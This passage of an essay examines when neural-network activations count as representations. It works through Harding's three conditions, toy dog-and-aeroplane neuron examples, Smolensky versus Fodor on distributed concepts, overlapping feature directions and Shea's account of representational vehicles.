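Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns the philosophical debate into three testable conditions. A set of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. To test the second, researchers change an activation so that probes' predictions of the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. If a model predicts "is" over "are" with 99% probability, removing information about whether the subject is singular should move both probabilities closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, because tense is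 unrelated to number.

When the input is the dog in the park, setting the shared neuron to zero stops the network from outputting "dog". A probe that detects an aeroplane when the shared and airport activations add up to more than 1.5 gives "no aeroplane" both before and after the change, and the park neuron's activation stays the same. So the layer uses information about dogs. The same test on an aeroplane at an airport shows that it also uses information about aeroplanes. Harding explicitly allows two contents to share one vehicle, so the layer can represent both.

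For the third condition, researchers correct what the activation indicates about the property, leave everything else alone and check whether the output improves. Suppose a dog in a dark park fails to activate the shared neuron. Changing its activation to 1 restores the answer "dog" without affecting the setting, so the original activation misrepresented the picture. No such correction exists for the sniffer dog, because the network outputs "dog" only if the park neuron is active, and activating it would make the layer represent a park. The layer has no state for a dog at an airport, so the failure is a missing distinction rather than a false value.

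The Bible neurons may be a real example of misrepresentation. If they represent 9.11 as a verse when it is a decimal, correcting this should improve the model's answers. Accuracy rose when Transluce set the neurons to zero, but this removes information rather than correcting it, and the experiment doesn't show that other properties stayed the same.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. A correct representation can still lead to a bad answer if later processing is faulty. The paper also objects that Harding's notion of representation is relative to a task, which suits experiments but not a general theory.

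The disjunction problem also affects the choice of which properties to hold constant. In park pictures without aeroplanes, "dog" and "dog or aeroplane" are true of the same pictures, so no change can remove one and leave the other. To conclude that the layer represents dogs, researchers have to leave "dog or aeroplane" out of the properties they hold constant, which assumes that it isn't a serious candidate. Harding acknowledges that the three conditions do little to settle which of several possible contents a state has.

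### Is one neuron the wrong unit?

Perhaps the puzzle arises only because we asked about one neuron. The shared neuron has the same value for a dog and an aeroplane, but the whole patterns, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), differ. In the 1980s, Paul Smolensky argued that in many networks concepts correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and that single units need not have an everyday meaning.

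Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that thoughts have parts that can be rearranged. Anyone who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog. If a layer just adds up the directions for "dog", "cat" and "chases", the two thoughts have the same activation vector.

Smolensky's answer was to combine each participant with its role by multiplication. Suppose the chaser's role has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the role of the one being chased has (−0.8, 0.6). Two neurons hold the dog's role and two more hold the cat's:

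| Thought | Dog's role | Cat's role |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chases the cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| The cat chases the dog | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

All four neurons are active in both cases, and no single neuron represents "chaser". But each pair encodes whether its animal is the chaser, because the pair's dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1 for the chaser and 0 for the other animal.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that such parts exist only in the mathematician's description, and that only the actual activations cause anything. It is fair to demand that the parts have causal effects, and in a neural network one can check whether they do. If the next layer's weights compute the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), that direction affects the result. If no later layer does anything equivalent, a probe may still find the direction, but calling it a vehicle does not help explain what the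 network does.

Besides neurons and directions, clusters of similar activations could be the vehicles that carry content, as Shea (2007) proposed in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single answer, because one network may contain several kinds of vehicle. Harding adds that an activation vector carries information only as one of a set of possible activations, and only relative to some way of decoding them.

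Looking at directions instead of neurons solves the puzzle when the directions are at right angles, as in the rotated layer from the first section. But the puzzle remains when directions overlap, like (1, 0) for dogs and (0.6, 0.8) for aeroplanes, because interference makes aeroplanes a second trigger for the dog direction.

### Is the overlap part of the concept?

On a pure similarity account, the overlap between the directions for dogs and aeroplanes has to be part of their content. The directions are 0.89 apart, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles, so the network represents dogs and aeroplanes as more alike than it otherwise would. In the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained on independent inputs, the overlaps varied from seed to seed. If overlaps are part of content, these networks had quite different concepts of the same classes, which is an awkward consequence.

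A defender could say that the network misrepresents how similar the two things are. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a contribution to a philosophy blog, draws a comparison with maps. Contour lines that are close together represent a steep slope, so a mapmaker can't also use their closeness to represent something unrelated. If closeness between directions always represents similarity, an accidental overlap still represents something about the world, but incorrectly, as a misplaced contour line does.

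On Shea's theory, the overlap is only a feature of the vehicle unless the network uses it. A structural relation contributes to content only if later processing depends on it and that dependence helps explain the system's success. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' network meets this condition, because one word served as evidence for the other. If a ReLU only removes the false signal that an overlap causes, the network succeeds despite the overlap, which therefore doesn't contribute to content.

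Harding's test can also separate the two concepts, but the result depends on how the dog information is removed. The simplest way is to delete the part of each activation that lies along (1, 0). For an aeroplane, this changes (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and reduces the reading along the aeroplane direction from 1 to 0.64. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network's concept of an aeroplane includes something of a dog. A better choice is to subtract (1, −0.75) from the activation for a dog, (1, 0), which leaves (0, 0.75). The dog reading falls from 1 to 0, while the aeroplane reading stays at 0.6. Since the two readings can vary independently, the tie between the concepts was in the vehicle.

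Once there are more features than dimensions, linear readings can no longer all be changed independently. With three directions in a plane, holding two readings constant also fixes the third. Harding notes that disturbing other readings is then unavoidable, and asks only that they stay approximately the same. A nonlinear readout can still separate the features. If the directions are 120 degrees apart and each reading passes through a ReLU, setting the layer to zero for a picture of a dog changes only the dog reading. Whether two concepts are separable therefore depends on both the angle between their directions and how later layers read them.

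An overlap can also start as an accident and become useful. Suppose the directions for dogs and aeroplanes overlap by chance, and engineers then train the network further on airport photographs in which sniffer dogs often stand near aeroplanes. Later layers might come to treat the dog signal as weak evidence of an aeroplane. The two directions need not have moved, so on a similarity account the content would be unchanged, but on Shea's account the overlap would have become part of the content.

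In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person. Landau and Keren explain that, on classical teleosemantic theories, the copy's states have no content because they have no history. Shea agrees that they have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as the copy learns from feedback. By the same reasoning, two networks with identical weights could differ in content in a way that examining the weights would not reveal. This could happen if training preserved the overlap in one network because it was useful, while the other got its weights by coincidence.
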